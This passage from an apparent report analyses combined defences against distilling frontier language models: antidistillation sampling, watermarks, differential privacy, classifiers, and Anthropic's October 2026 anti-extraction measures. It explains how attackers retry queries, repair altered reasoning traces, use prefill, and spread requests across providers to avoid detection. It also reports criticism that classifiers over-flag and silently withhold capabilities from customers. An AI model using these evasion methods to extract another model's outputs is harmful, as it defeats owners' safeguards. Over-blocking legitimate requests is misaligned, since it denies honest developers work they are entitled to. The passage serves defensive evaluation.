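The attacker needs five attempts on average to get an unaltered answer, so the combined defences make each such answer five times as expensive rather than blocking it. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which favours the attacker. A detector that reacts to a prompt's content will flag the same prompt every time, and one that links accounts may catch the attacker because of the repetition.

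In this simple model, altering every answer avoids the problem, because asking again never reveals an exact answer. Real attackers can do better than those in the model. Libon and colleagues showed that attackers can repair altered answers without identifying them first. Traces from antidistillation sampling often contain repeated passages, and deleting these passages took no extra queries. At every setting where the target kept at least 70% accuracy, copies trained on the cleaned traces beat a model that had never seen the target's answers.

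Restricting the API can make altered answers harder to repair. Some services let customers supply the opening words of the model's reply. In the same study, using this feature raised the copy's accuracy by about five more points, because the rest of the reply became less distorted. Anthropic removed the feature from its models starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An owner who alters answers has good reason to remove it too, even though neither measure would protect much alone.

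Other combinations are harder to predict. Libon and colleagues say that summarising a model's reasoning could interact with antidistillation sampling, but their experiments didn't include summaries. They argue that without an agreed description of the attacker, nobody can work out from separate tests how two defences will perform together.

### Defences that undermine each other

A second defence can also weaken the first. Szyller and Asokan (2023) looked for such conflicts by pairing each of three ownership checks with each of two safeguards against other threats, using images of handwritten digits, images of clothing and the CIFAR-10 dataset.

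| Ownership check | What the evidence is | Safeguards paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model watermark | Planted wrong labels for secret inputs | Differential privacy; adversarial training |
| Data watermark | A mark in the training data that models trained on it pick up | Differential privacy; adversarial training |
| Dataset inference | Traces of the owner's training data | Differential privacy; adversarial training |

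Here differential privacy acts during training and limits the influence of any one example. Adversarial training teaches the model to resist inputs altered to fool it. Szyller and Asokan counted a conflict if combining two defences reduced the model's accuracy, its resistance to altered inputs or the strength of the ownership evidence too much. They found conflicts in several pairs.

A watermark that relies on the model memorising odd labels for a few secret inputs may fail if the model is also trained with differential privacy, which is designed to limit how much a few examples can affect the model. An owner who adds differential privacy to protect customers' records may therefore lose the means of proving a theft.

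Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) turned this kind of reasoning into a method for predicting conflicts, called Def\Con. It considers whether two defences act before, during or after training, and looks for two problems when the owner applies them in a given order:

- The first defence depends on a weakness that the second removes, as a watermark depends on memorisation.
- The second defence makes changes that override those of the first.

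The method requires no changes to the defences. Its predictions were 90% accurate on eight combinations from earlier research and 81% accurate on 30 new ones. These figures are probably averages of separate rates for combinations that work and combinations that conflict, because neither 90% of eight nor 81% of 30 is a whole number. With 81% accuracy on new combinations, an owner can use the method to decide what to test first but should still run the test.

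The same reasoning suggests conflicts among the defences for language models. If an owner watermarks a reasoning trace and then has a second model rewrite it, the rewriting replaces the words that carry the watermark. The owner can avoid this by applying the watermark last or having the rewriting model add it. Another conflict is harder to avoid. If altered answers teach a copy less, the copy may also inherit less of any watermark in them, so successful prevention could weaken later proof of ownership.

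A defence against one risk can also increase another. Asokan describes a rule of thumb for predicting this, which is to look for factors that affect both the defence and the risk. For example, if a defence and an attack both work better when a model memorises more, strengthening the defence probably helps the attack. A watermark that relies on memorisation might therefore make it easier for an attacker to discover whether someone's record was in the training data.

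### The three measures US agencies recommend

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI urge American AI companies to take three measures together. The first is to detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. The agencies mention new accounts that use their full allowance at once, traffic on the scale of a large company, and usage out of proportion to the subscription. A single subscriber rarely sends requests day and night, but a team of developers sharing one subscription may.

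The second measure is to alter responses "subtly" for suspected attackers, to make the data less useful to them. This is the design in the first row of the worked example, and it is weak against attackers who check for altered answers, as the Chinese developers do.

The third is to share intelligence between model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, which can reveal attacks that no company could detect alone. Suppose each of three providers investigates a customer after 1,000 suspicious requests, and an attacker sends 800 to each. None of them investigates, although together they have received 2,400. The providers still need a way to recognise the attacker as one customer, and they would have to exchange information about honest customers too.

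The recommendations complement each other, since detection identifies whose answers to alter and shared records improve detection. But the agencies give no measurements of how well the combination works.

Silent alteration also raises a question of fairness. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* criticises Anthropic for secretly withholding some capabilities from people who appear to be developing frontier language models. It argues that this category has blurred boundaries and that Anthropic's classifiers have tended to flag too much. According to the essay, Anthropic handled suspected distillation more openly, by switching to a weaker model and saying so. Disclosing the switch lets honest customers complain or rephrase their requests, but it also lets attackers start retrying at once.

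### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced the largest reported success of a combined defence, a cut of around 90% to 99% in harvested data. The company measured the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

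Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) describes several measures that work together:

- A two-stage classifier looks for requests that try to retrieve Claude's hidden reasoning.
- Customers can no longer move reasoning records freely between models, conversations and accounts.
- API accounts opened since 31 August can't edit certain earlier parts of a conversation on compatible models.
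- Accounts that repeatedly attempt extraction face tighter usage limits or a ban. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the benefit of two stages in a system that blocks harmful requests. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes only what it flags to a slower, more accurate one. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

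Suppose the first stage flags 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those. The system then refuses only 0.05% of honest requests, and the expensive classifier runs on about a twentieth of the traffic. If the stages catch 98% and 95% of extraction, and their errors are independent, together they catch 93%. The combination is better for honest customers and cheaper to run, but it catches slightly less extraction than either stage alone.

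According to Radar Digital, Anthropic puts its false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, a developer who sends a million legitimate requests a month could have up to 1,000 blocked, and the errors probably fall mostly on developers whose work resembles extraction. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for certain requests that it blocks before Claude replies, so a developer may pay for the classifier's mistake. Some developers had to update their software for the new restrictions.

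Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the measures at once, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last. It also estimated the reduction itself, and could count only the extraction it recognised on its own platform. If some attackers now escape notice, the true reduction is smaller than the estimate.

The figures also don't show whether the combination was better than one good measure, because Anthropic introduced the measures at different times and reports only one overall reduction. The classifier may have caused nearly all of that reduction, or the account limits may have been essential. To show which, Anthropic would have to publish the extraction rate after each change, or switch the measures off one at a time in a test.

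An accurate count of stolen tokens wouldn't measure how good the copies are. In the Interconnects article, Lambert calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". A copy may improve most from the first part of the data collected. The earlier estimate put Alibaba's exchanges at about 1.5 trillion tokens. A similar campaign that lost 90% to 99% of that would still have 15 to 150 billion tokens. One late stage of Olmo 3's training used 20 billion.

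That comparison is rough because the reported cut concerns reasoning, not every token Claude writes. Attackers can still collect ordinary answers, including finished computer programs, which contain much of what a copy needs to learn. They can also buy old conversations or switch to another company's model. In either case, Anthropic's count would fall even though the copies kept improving.

Anthropic could test the effect on copies directly by training one open model on the data that a typical campaign collected before the changes, and an identical one on what the same campaign could collect now. If the second model were nearly as good as the first, the changes would have done little to weaken copies, despite cutting stolen reasoning by 99%.
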